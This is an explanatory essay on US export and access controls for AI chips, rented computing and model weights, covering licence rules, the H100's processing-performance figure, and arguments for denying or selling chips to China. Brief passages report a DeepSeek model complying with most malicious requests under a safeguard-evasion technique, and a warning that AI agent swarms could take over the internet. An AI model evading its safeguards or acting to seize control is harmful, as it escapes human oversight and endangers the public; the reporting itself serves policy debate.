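# Should AI export and access controls differ between countries? Justification, enforcement and the size of the capability gap

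## What is controlled, and the ways a rule can differ by country

Export controls are laws that set which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that companies use to train and run modern artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 it also restricted computing power that foreign companies rent abroad and, in one case, particular AI models.

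The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules for civilian goods with military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The EAR's AI rules are asymmetric controls, meaning that their strictness depends on the recipient's country, ownership or nationality. A company in Japan can order the fastest processors without a licence, whereas a company in China needs one and for most of the period has had to expect a refusal.

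Defenders of asymmetric controls argue that only some governments pose a danger, so a rule that treated all countries equally would either let dangerous buyers in or shut harmless ones out. Critics object that the controls are unfair, doubt that they work, or both. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how far Chinese AI trails American AI (the capability gap), whether the controls widen that gap, and how much gets past them.

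### Four things a government can restrict

An AI chip is a physical object that only a few factories in the world can make, and a buyer cannot copy it. The American company NVIDIA rates its widely used H100 chip at up to 700 watts, so a server with eight of them needs up to 5.6 kilowatts for the chips alone. A chip normally travels as freight and passes through customs with paperwork. After delivery it is harder to trace, because the first buyer may resell it. BIS can send officials to look for the chip, but BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the EAR that defines what the regulations cover, commits those officials to respect the host country's laws as far as possible.

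Customers can also use computing power without acquiring the chips. A company in Shanghai can rent time on processors in a Malaysian data centre, send its program and data there, and download the finished model. The chips stay in Malaysia, and computing time cannot be copied or stored for later use. The operator's records of accounts, payments and usage should help trace rentals, but a customer can rent through another company, and the operator may not know what the customer's program is doing.

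Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying them costs next to nothing, leaves the original in place and may leave no trace. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Open-weight models like these are generally outside the EAR, because the regulations exempt software and technology that the owner has made public without restrictions on further distribution. A control on weights therefore works only for closed models, and only as long as no copy has leaked.

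Most people use a strong model without having its weights. They send requests over a network to the developer's computers and get answers back. The developer can ask for a name, record each request and close an account immediately, so this is the easiest kind of access to monitor and withdraw. But anyone can copy the answers, and a rival with enough of them can train its own model to imitate the original, a practice called distillation.

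Renting a chip and querying a model are both forms of remote access: the user never takes possession of the chip or the weights. That fits poorly with a body of law built around the movement of goods. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of November 2026, the agency got round the difficulty by attaching the restriction to the chip, so that an exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre that will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. (The rule's text has "Super Intelligence", or SI, where one would expect "artificial intelligence". US government documents have used the term since Executive Order 14434, and it does not mean a superhuman system.)

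### The vocabulary of US export law

The EAR cover all items in the United States and all US-origin items anywhere in the world. They also cover foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content, usually 25 per cent of the value, or 10 per cent if the goods are going to one of a few countries such as Iran. Some foreign goods are covered if they contain any controlled US content.

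The foreign direct product rule extends that jurisdiction much further. An item that a foreign factory makes still falls under the EAR if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if the factory, or a piece of equipment essential to production there, is itself such a product. Chip factories around the world depend on American design software and machines, so BIS can regulate a processor that a factory in Taiwan made and that has never been in the United States. The rule now has many versions, each with its own list of products and of destinations or users. BIS (2024) added more in December 2024.

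Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, who will receive it, how they will use it, and what kind of movement is involved. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. For example, a server is exported when it is shipped from California to a distributor in Singapore, reexported when the distributor ships it to Malaysia, and transferred in-country when its new owner sells it to someone else in Malaysia. Goods that only pass through a country count as exports to their final destination, so an exporter cannot avoid the rules by choosing an indirect route.

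A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, without a shipment, by showing, explaining or sending it. BIS treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

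A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Applicants for AI chip licences must attach a purchase order, and BIS generally limits the licensed quantity to the amount ordered, according to the regulations as reprinted by CustomsMobile. A licence exception is a standing permission that replaces the individual licence if the exporter meets its conditions. Exceptions can also differ by country. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) requires exporters to notify BIS of exports of certain chips to arms-embargoed countries, but not of exports of the same chips to other listed countries.

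BIS judges each licence application under a review policy. Under a presumption of approval or denial, the applicant can expect that outcome unless there is a strong reason against it. Case-by-case review carries no such expectation. Two buyers who both need a licence can therefore have very different chances of getting one. The policy may also depend on where the goods are shipped from. When BIS moved certain chips for China to case-by-case review in January 2026, the change covered only shipments from the United States. The law firm Covington noted in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026) that reexports of the same chips still faced a presumption of denial.

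Review policy can also make a rule that covers every country unequal in practice. Japan in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024 put advanced chipmaking machines on their control lists for all regions, whereas the United States had named particular countries. Under the Japanese and Dutch rules, every foreign customer needs a licence, and the officials who read the applications decide who gets one.

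An end-use control requires a licence because of what the recipient will do with an item, even if the recipient could otherwise buy it freely. It usually depends on the exporter's "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. BIS can also impose licence requirements that apply to named parties. An is-informed letter requires one company to get a licence for specified exports, while the Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported that BIS warned in May 2025 that foreign parties may be added to the list, even if they have not broken any export rule, for training AI models for Chinese companies where the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

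### How the rules measure a chip

Any control on "advanced" chips needs a number, and the number in the EAR is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Most of a neural network's computation consists of these operations. Manufacturers count each as two operations, so the speed on the datasheet is twice the MacTOPS. TPP is that speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

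NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the fastest version of the H100, with an asterisk. NVIDIA (2024) explains in an earlier datasheet that such figures assume "sparsity", a technique for skipping part of the arithmetic when many of a model's numbers are zero, and that speeds without it are half as high. The EAR count dense operations, which don't use this technique. The dense speed is 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of 15,832.

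With 16-bit numbers the H100 runs half as fast but each operation counts double, so the result is again about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from looking weaker when its maker quotes the speed for longer numbers. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest counts. In 64-bit arithmetic, for example, the H100 reaches only 67 × 64 = 4,288. An order of 1,000 chips totals 15.8 million, a figure applicants have to state on the licence form.

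The main threshold for data-centre chips is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's figure. The original rule, which BIS (2022) published in October 2022, controlled a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded with versions for China with slower links and about the same processing speed. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed condition and added a test of performance density, TPP divided by chip area, to catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

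Someone also has to confirm the figure. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory that exports an advanced processor to presume that the processor is above the threshold and meant for data centres, unless the factory rebuts the presumption in a way the rule allows.

### Five criteria and one invented buyer

Suppose a company called Kenari is registered in Malaysia and runs a data centre in Johor. A company in Shenzhen owns all of Kenari. The chief engineer is a Chinese citizen and the other staff are Malaysian. Kenari wants to buy a thousand H100 chips. Whether it needs a licence depends on which facts about Kenari the rule is based on.

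Destination is the simplest criterion. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and the most important for AI is Country Group D:5. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes this group as the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, Russia and Iran, and the AI chip rules add Macau. The October 2022 controls targeted China. A year later, BIS (2023) extended the chip controls to groups D:1 and D:4, except for countries also in the friendly groups A:5 or A:6. License applications for D:5 and Macau faced a presumption of denial, while those for other destinations faced a presumption of approval.

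Malaysia was in none of the restricted groups, so the destination alone did not require a licence for Kenari's chips. In November 2026, BIS put Malaysia among five countries with an unacceptable risk of diversion, which means that a legally exported item is passed on to a recipient or use that is not allowed. Kenari now needs a licence, as does a Malaysian hospital chain with no tie to China, but an American company's data centre in Malaysia does not, provided that it meets certain reporting requirements.

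The headquarters test assigns a company to the country where it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. Kenari's parent is in Shenzhen, so Kenari's own address makes no difference. Under this test, it has needed a licence since 17 November 2023, when the revised chip rule took effect, and it does not get the presumption of approval that a locally owned Malaysian firm would have. Without the test, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in any unrestricted country and order chips there.

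For a year, exporters were unsure whether BIS still applied the headquarters test. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme issued in January 2025, had incorporated the headquarters requirement for the strongest chips, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. On 31 May 2026, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the older requirement still applied. The decision not to enforce the rule covered only buyers without a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that servers and other products containing the chips also need a licence.

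BIS presented this as a clarification. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported it as the administration closing a gap it had left open for a year, but did not count the chips shipped in that time. Both accounts are partly right. The regulation required a licence throughout, but BIS had said publicly that it would not enforce the scheme that by then contained the requirement. The guidance also lets data centres keep using and servicing the chips they have, until further notice. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports of Advanced Computing*, read this as covering chips that may have arrived without a valid licence. The lasting consequence for exporters is that, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, they must find out who is behind a customer before they ship.

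A rule can also depend on what share of a company an owner holds. If the Shenzhen company held only 40 per cent of Kenari and a Malaysian family held the rest, Kenari would arguably have no Chinese parent and would pass the headquarters test. In September 2025 BIS adopted a percentage rule for the Entity List, which extends the restrictions on listed organisations to any foreign company of which they own at least half. In November 2025 it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026.

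Some rules also depend on a person's nationality. Kenari's chief engineer is Chinese, but this does not affect the company's purchase of chips. eCFR's *Regional stability* exempts deemed exports from the licence requirements for AI chips and their technology, so an American chip company can employ Chinese engineers without a licence under those provisions. Other entries in the same section do depend on citizenship. For the technology behind the newest transistor design ("gate-all-around"), and for some quantum technology, a company may share it with most foreign staff but in general needs a licence for new employees from groups D:1 and D:5. If Kenari sent its chief engineer to California to study this transistor technology, he would need a licence and his Malaysian colleague would not, even though the same Chinese parent company pays them both.

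Under an end-use rule, whether Kenari needs a licence depends on how it plans to use the chips. The November 2026 restriction on data centres exempts commercial recommender systems, so Kenari would not need a licence on this ground if it planned to recommend products for a Chinese online shop. It would need one if it planned to rent a significant share of its capacity to a Beijing laboratory for training a large model. Of all the criteria, end use is the most closely tied to the feared harm. It is also hard to verify, because the exporter has to judge a plan, and chips used to recommend products one month can be used to train a model the next.

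The last criterion is the power of the item. An H100, at 15,832, is far above the threshold. If Kenari bought chips well below it, the AI chip rules would not stop the purchase, whether or not its parent was Chinese. BIS combines power with geography, so a second tier of somewhat weaker chips needs a licence only for the restricted country groups. A control based on power alone would treat Kenari, the hospital chain and the American data centre identically, so it would not be asymmetric.

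The actual regulations combine these criteria, and a buyer needs a licence if any one requirement applies to it. Two requirements have applied to Kenari since November 2026.

### Chronology, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS announces controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China.
- 25 October 2023: BIS publishes the revised chip rule, with the headquarters test, in force from 17 November.
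- 4 April 2024: BIS amends the chip rule and its licence exceptions.
- 5 December 2024: BIS publishes further foreign direct product rules and changes to the Entity List.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which adds a control on closed model weights.
- 16 January 2025: BIS publishes due-diligence duties for the makers of advanced chips.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
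- 30 September 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed organisations own by half or more.
- 12 November 2025: BIS suspends that extension until 9 November 2026.
- 15 January 2026: BIS, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moves NVIDIA's H200 and comparable chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that the headquarters test remains in force.
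- June 2026: the US government issues an order against two models of the AI company Anthropic.
- 19 November 2026: BIS publishes the rule on remote access to chips, adds licence requirements for five countries and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

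## The case for denying advanced AI to a rival

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS announced the first controls on AI chips, the US national security adviser described a new aim for export controls. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", which required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain key technologies. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as fundamental as advanced logic and memory chips. Sales to China had been acceptable once a product was old enough, but under the new standard any sale that helps China catch up counts as a loss. Sullivan also said that year's restrictions on Russia had forced its military to use chips from dishwashers, and he concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces as well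 as deny them new technology.

The best-known defender of this view outside government is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported that when the US moved to let NVIDIA sell its H200 chip to China in January 2026, he compared the sale to giving nuclear weapons to North Korea. In September 2026 he called on democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", which NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* noted echoed the Biden administration. Anthropic stands to gain from the controls because it competes with Chinese developers and buys chips instead of selling them. This interest is a reason to check the company's factual claims, but it does not refute its arguments.

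The Republican congressman Michael Lawler argued that renting chips through the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" controls on physical shipments. His bill to extend the controls to remote access passed the House, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

Their case rests on five premises:

1. Advanced AI gives a state military and intelligence power.
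2. Computing power limits how good a rival's AI can be and how widely the rival can use it.
3. The United States and its allies control the supply of computing power.
4. By denying it to the rival, they can therefore keep a lead.
5. They will use the lead well.

### Three aims behind one policy

Defenders of denial give three different reasons for wanting it, often in the same text, and each would justify a somewhat different rule.

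One reason to deny advanced AI to a rival is to prevent particular military uses. BIS justified the November 2026 rule this way, citing dangers that included more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A government with only this aim would leave harmless uses alone, as BIS tried to do by exempting commercial recommender systems. In a footnote to his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei says he wants to keep authoritarian countries from military dominance, and that everyone should share in the benefits of AI to science and medicine.

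In the main text of the same essay, Amodei has a larger aim, which is a general lead over China. He expected AI that outperforms almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He argued that the world would be "bipolar" if China could get those chips, but that the United States and its allies might take a commanding and long-lasting lead if it could not. On this reasoning, Chinese progress in civilian AI is also a disadvantage for the United States, because AI speeds up research and economic growth.

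The remaining aim is to gain time for safety work. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk soon after the essay, Amodei gave a hypothetical in which the US was two years ahead and could spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. If the two countries were level, neither could pause without falling behind.

The aims can conflict. Every month spent on caution shortens the general lead. A Chinese military laboratory with a few thousand smuggled chips might build a dangerous cyber weapon even if the United States kept its general lead. Washington may also find it harder to reach an agreement with Beijing on the most dangerous uses if it is openly trying to stay as far ahead as it can.

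### From AI to military power

Amodei calls the AI systems he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines 100 million of these geniuses, of whom a government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, weapons research and intelligence. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. The comparison illustrates a forecast that nobody can check yet.

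The evidence from existing systems is narrower. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyber operations. Its best example is an American model, Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could have used the same ability to break in. The paper argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first access to it.

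Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics should count for so little. Sullivan (2026) shares part of this doubt, writing in *The Tech High Ground*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, that being first to a discovery is no longer enough if others deploy it faster or control the inputs. Amodei sees China's larger industrial base as a reason to seek a lead in AI. Because China could also direct more talent and money to military uses, he argues, equal AI would leave it stronger overall. But this does not show that a lead in models would outweigh factories. The case that it would is strongest for cyber operations, where a model's output can itself be the weapon, whereas drones and missiles still have to be manufactured.

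Denial also harms civilians, since a chip that could help steer drones could also help design medicines. Amodei proposes keeping the chips and the weights at home and selling access over the network. Chinese researchers could then rent a model to develop cancer drugs, while the developer blocked questions about hydrogen bombs or the location of nuclear submarines. His own company, Anthropic, does not offer this. Its head of national security policy told a Senate hearing that since September 2025 it has refused access to users in restricted regions such as China, and to companies anywhere that are majority-owned from those regions (Chhabra, 2025). The risk of distillation is a practical reason for such caution.

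Defenders add that no large Chinese company is reliably civilian. Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council before he joined Anthropic. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he says that Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services when the entrepreneur Jack Ma disappeared from view. He thinks it has been safe to assume since then that the military will use anything useful these companies have. If so, a control that tried to spare civilian buyers would still let technology reach the military. Controls would still harm patients and researchers, and neither Chhabra nor Amodei estimates how much.

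### Computing power as the limit

Amodei's argument for the second premise starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers spend more computing power on training them. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million solves 40 per cent, and one that costs $100 million solves 60 per cent. Better methods lower the cost of reaching each level, so an innovation that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach 40 per cent for $5 million. He guessed that such improvements cut the cost of a given ability by a factor of about four each year.

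The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to refute this when it reported training a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) described that figure as a challenge to common assumptions about cost. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) concluded that the controls might be speeding China up by pushing its engineers to get more out of limited computing power.

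Defenders first reply that the figure covers too little. In written testimony to the House science committee, the analyst Gregory Allen pointed out that it leaves out the hundreds of experiments before the final training run. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion. Defenders also argue that efficiency does not remove the need for chips, because developers who learn to train a model more cheaply put the savings into a better model, and whoever has more chips gains more from the same idea. Anthropic adds that finding such ideas takes experiments, which also use computing power.

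That reply is convincing about relative position. It is weaker about any fixed danger, because an ability that only the richest developer can afford today gets cheaper every year. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Suppose that each side uses the same share of it for its largest training run, and that costs fall fourfold a year for both. China could then train the equivalent of today's best American model after

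log(11) ÷ log(4) ≈ 1.7 years.

If costs fell tenfold a year, the delay would be about one year. This calculation is crude, but it shows that under the defenders' own assumptions, a rival would still get a given ability, only later. Amodei accepts this and told ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years was not feasible.

Chips also limit how much a country can use AI, because every request to a model takes processor time. A country with few chips might obtain an excellent model but be unable to run many copies of it. This part of the premise holds even if the country steals the model, distills it or downloads it for free. The limit matters a great deal in Amodei's scenario, where power comes from millions of copies working at once.

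### Who holds the chokepoints, and for how long

Chhabra told the senators that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands dominate this supply chain. Anthropic cites an analysis that projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. China has no access to extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need.

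Critics reply that denial gives China a reason to build its own industry, which would eliminate the chokepoint. Sullivan answers that Chinese leaders had made this a national priority and spent heavily on it before the United States considered the controls. That is a good answer to the claim that the controls created the ambition, but they could still have strengthened it, for example by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from NVIDIA.

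Amodei gives a different answer, based on timing. He concedes that China will probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but thinks the decisive period will come by 2030 at the latest, so what happens afterwards is "almost irrelevant". Someone who expects powerful AI in the 2040s should draw nearly the opposite conclusion, because denial would use up American leverage before it matters most. Much of the disagreement about whether controls backfire is therefore about when powerful AI will arrive.

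China also controls supplies that the United States needs. It has restricted exports of processed rare earths and magnets during trade disputes, and under a 2025 truce between the two governments, Beijing kept exporting rare earths in return for lower tariffs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington had to "tread carefully" for this reason, and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. Sullivan would diversify supply, starting with the inputs whose loss would hurt most, but admits that full independence is probably out of reach. Until the allies diversify, the premise that they control the supply of computing power is only partly true.

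A chokepoint also doesn't help if the chips get through anyway. Amodei never expected the controls to stop tens of thousands of chips, but he argues that $10 billion of trade is hard to hide, even though $1 billion can stay hidden. His figures for DeepSeek imply a price of about $20,000 a chip, so a million chips would cost $20 billion.

### What a lead provokes

If denial works and the gap grows, the rival will respond, and its response may leave the leader less safe. Bauschard asks what China would do if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The more decisive that advantage would be, the stronger China's reason to prevent it through sabotage, retaliation or, in the worst case, force. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, the political scientist and former ambassador McFaul observes that China's dependence on the world economy makes an invasion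 of Taiwan more damaging for its leaders. He supports limits on technology that threatens US security, but a complete break with China would remove that restraint.

Sullivan's reply is diplomacy. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he summed up the Biden administration's approach as "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to avoid conflict. He can point to Biden and Xi Jinping's 2024 agreement that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. He rejects full decoupling and wants a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on a short list of technologies.

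He and Amodei both expect a lead to strengthen the American position in negotiations. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Salib (2026) disagrees about what a lead could achieve. He argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently second, so the United States should threaten to restrict trade to win limits that bind both sides. His proposal needs the power to deny access but gives up the goal of a permanent lead. Supporters of the largest possible lead therefore have to explain why China would sign a deal that preserves it.

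### Spending the lead

The safety argument depends on what the leader does with the extra time. Amodei notes that American developers can slow down together because one law can bind all of them. No law covers both American and Chinese developers, and opponents of US regulation say that China would jump ahead if American companies slowed down. Amodei thinks they are right about this, and concludes that the United States needs a lead over China to be able to regulate its own developers.

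Anthropic also argues that American companies have better safety practices. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In tests by a US government centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These results favour the American companies, but refusals and disclosure are weak evidence of whether a company would delay a product it wanted to sell.

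Critics doubt that American developers would use any of their lead to be more cautious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but reads him as committed to racing, and thinks the adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely. The chip controls don't require American developers to slow down. Anthropic's 2026 paper recommends tighter controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI, but doesn't specify how much of a 12 to 24 month lead should go to safety.

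Elsewhere Amodei has more specifically proposed compulsory testing of the strongest models and a government power to block their release, and in September 2026 he called for the whole industry to slow down. President Trump rejected that call as part of a conspiracy that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). So fear of China was still used as an argument against slowing down while American models were ahead. Defenders can reply that a larger lead might make the fear less persuasive, but they have not said how large a lead would be enough, and an administration that wants to win by as much as possible has no obvious point at which to stop. This premise has the least evidence of the five.

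### Why the holder matters

Supporters of denial defend export rules that treat a Japanese and a Chinese company differently, even if the chip is equally powerful in both places, because they think the danger comes from the combination of the technology and the government that can command it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that his concern was with authoritarian government wherever it exists, and that he would gladly hire DeepSeek's engineers. Anthropic argues in its paper that AI makes the form of government matter more. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse or be too few, but AI could remove that limit.

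Amodei warns that even a democratic government with an army of autonomous drones could turn it on its own citizens, and he wants a ban on the domestic use of such weapons. But he thinks courts, elections and legislatures give democracies a chance of restraining such power.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the inference that a government that represses its own people also threatens other countries. The essay argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic that does not make a country dangerous to others, and points out that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from AI-enabled repression. Anthropic can respond by citing external conduct, since it accuses the Chinese government of hacking foreign companies and agencies and of exporting surveillance technology to other autocrats. But that response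 justifies controls by a country's conduct, and a rule based on conduct would not necessarily cover the same countries as a rule based on regime type.

US rules follow neither principle closely. The November 2026 requirement for Brazil and Indonesia, both electoral democracies, is based on the risk of diversion. Amodei proposes a coalition whose members share chips freely and deny them to adversaries. It would begin with democracies and admit other countries that meet its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. A country could then escape unequal treatment by changing its behaviour, which makes such treatment easier to defend than a permanent ranking.

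### What would count against the view

Amodei has named two things that might change his mind. One is a more liberal China. He said his view would be completely different if the country had taken that path over the past 10 or 15 years. The other is compelling evidence that AI threatens every country, which might persuade both powers to slow down together. By September 2026 he was warning in an essay that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he still asked for the chip controls to stay.

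Sullivan proposes a broader test, writing that the policy will have failed if the United States pulls ahead on some measure but its people are no more secure or prosperous.

The case for denial also depends on China's limited ability to make its own AI chips. If Chinese factories could nearly match NVIDIA in the number and quality of chips they supply, denial would cost American companies sales and achieve little. Chhabra accepts this in principle, since he describes the advantage as lasting only until China can make the technology itself.

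The premise that computing power limits Chinese developers is harder to test. In January 2025, Amodei explained DeepSeek's success as a "crossover point" at which a new training method was still so cheap that several companies could produce good models with it. He said this would soon stop being true as spending grew. Chinese developers have stayed close since then, which Anthropic attributes to their talent, together with smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation. That explanation may be correct, but it means the size of the gap can't refute the premise, because supporters of the controls can take a wide gap as evidence that they work and a narrow one as evidence that they need tightening. A better test would be to close those channels. If smuggling, rental and distillation all fell sharply and Chinese models still kept pace for a year or two, computing power would not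 be the limit that the denial argument assumes.

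## The case for selling to the rival, a step behind the best

Other Americans who want to stay ahead of China think selling it chips will help. Jensen Huang, who ran NVIDIA until he resigned in November 2026, has argued this more publicly than anyone. David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, made the case inside the White House. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, made it policy. Some members of the administration were never persuaded. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) listed Secretary of State Marco Rubio among the supporters of tighter controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November 2026 that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict some of NVIDIA's chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

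IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'* reports that Huang, in remarks prepared for Congress on 1 December 2026, accepted that national security must set the limits on chip sales. He also wanted the United States to get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Within those limits, he thinks conceding the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country", as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). NVIDIA would profit from access to China's AI market, which Huang has put at $50 billion, so his factual claims need the same checking as Anthropic's.

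### How sales could hold a rival back

The argument begins with CUDA, the software platform that NVIDIA built for its own chips and that most AI developers write their programs for. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite some of its code, tune it again and put up with the kinds of faults that NVIDIA's customers reported years ago. The longer it stays with NVIDIA, the more code it would have to move. Meanwhile, Huawei loses revenue and the complaints from demanding customers that it needs to improve its chips.

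If a ban stops Chinese developers from buying NVIDIA's chips, they have to make Huawei's work, and Huawei gets a home market without foreign competition, from which it can expand abroad. Huang told Congress that the United States had made this mistake with 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier. The comparison is loose because the United States had no large maker of 5G base stations for export controls to hold back, whereas NVIDIA already leads the market for AI chips.

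Defenders add that sales pay for research, since a chip designer spends billions before it sells the first unit and uses profit from older designs to help fund the next one. But Chinese sales add to that profit only if they come on top of other sales, and in 2026 they may not have. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule on rented chips could cost NVIDIA between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, replied that the backlog of orders for its newest chips was large enough to keep total revenue from suffering, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If NVIDIA can sell everything it makes elsewhere, it does not need Chinese customers to fund its research, though it might need them in a slump.

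### Exporting American AI to everyone else

The same reasoning led the administration to promote exports to third countries. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed to supply the full American "stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American alliance, and warned that countries without an American offer would turn to China. An executive order that month set up the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies propose complete packages and the government helps with finance and diplomacy. Sacks proposed judging the AI race by market share, with the United States winning if most of the world ran on American chips and models.

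Kessler used this reasoning in July 2026, when he told Congress he did not want to replace the AI Diffusion Rule because the rule would have stymied the global AI ecosystem. A few days earlier, the administration had made it easier to send NVIDIA's chips to the United Arab Emirates.

The dependence argument is stronger in these countries than in China. Most of them have no chip industry to protect, and an American data centre there takes a customer away from Huawei. The main risk is that the chips, or time on them, will end up with Chinese companies. The Action Plan therefore also recommended better enforcement and ways to verify where chips are. The November 2026 rule exempts American companies, so they can keep building in the five countries that now need licences.

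### What "a step behind" requires

The sales policy brings back the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022. Trump explained it most plainly in a November 2026 Fox News interview, saying he would let NVIDIA sell its Blackwell chips to China in "two years or three years" because the company would have something newer by then (*Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*, The Straits Times).

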